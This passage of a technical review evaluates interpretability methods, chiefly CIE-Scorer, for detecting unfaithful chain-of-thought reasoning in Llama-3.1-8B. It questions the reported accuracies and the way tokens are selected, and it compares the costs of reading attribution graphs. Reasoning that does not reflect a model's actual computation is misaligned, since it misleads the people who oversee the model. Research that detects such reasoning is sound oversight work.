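A link in the new graph therefore means that two sentences are adjacent or similar, not that a feature in one affected the other. CIE-Scorer couldn't detect such an effect, since each sentence's graph excludes features from all other sentences.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

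| Questions | CIE-Scorer's accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% |

The gains in F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, were smaller, between 1.4 and 4.2 points. The methods may also not have been tested on exactly the same examples. On the misconception questions, the accuracies of all the methods that don't use circuits are possible on a test of 90 items, but 78.0% is not.

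Selecting tokens by both entropy and replacement seems to work better than using either alone. Entropy alone lowered accuracy by 11 points on logic and 8 on misconceptions, and replacement alone lowered it by 8 and 10, respectively. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show how much careful selection matters.

These detection tests show that the compressed graphs carry information about whether people judged the reasoning faithful, but a detector can succeed even when the graphs explain the reasoning badly. Switching off the features in a sentence's graph and letting the model continue would test the explanation itself.

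### Cost, and what selection can decide

Reading the graphs would take far longer than computing them. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two to compute each graph of their 14B model, so 300 tokens would take 5 to 10 hours, and somewhat more as the text grew longer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph of a short factual prompt in Gemma-2 2B typically has 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced reader about two hours to read. At that rate, reading 300 graphs would take 600 hours.

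Birardi and Paulo automate part of the reading with a program that groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. It sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in one graph into eight labelled groups. To test such groups, they suppressed the groups for one US state and amplified the groups for another. The model then produced the second state's capital in 73% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. They count a success when the first piece of the capital's name appears, so the figure doesn't show whether the model completed the name.

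CIE-Scorer traces only selected tokens. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than an earlier method that traces every token, and it used about half the memory. The earlier method ran out of memory on two of the four question sets.

But the choice of tokens can also determine the explanation. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of a token was, which has little to do with how much later tokens depend on that token. The newline after a line of verse is easy to predict, so an entropy filter would probably discard it, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B represent their plan for the rhyme at that newline. CIE-Scorer would then exclude the newline's features as sources and divide the credit among the remaining tokens. The resulting graph could look complete but lack the feature that determined the rhyme.

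*Thought Anchors* (2025) selects sentences by their effect on the final answer. It compares the final answers in 100 continuations after a given sentence with those after a sentence of different meaning. This requires a great deal of generation and can't single out a token within a sentence. Whichever rule picks the tokens to trace from, the researcher can still allow source features at every position. This saves less computation, but a plan represented at a newline could then appear in the graph even if the newline wasn't selected for tracing.
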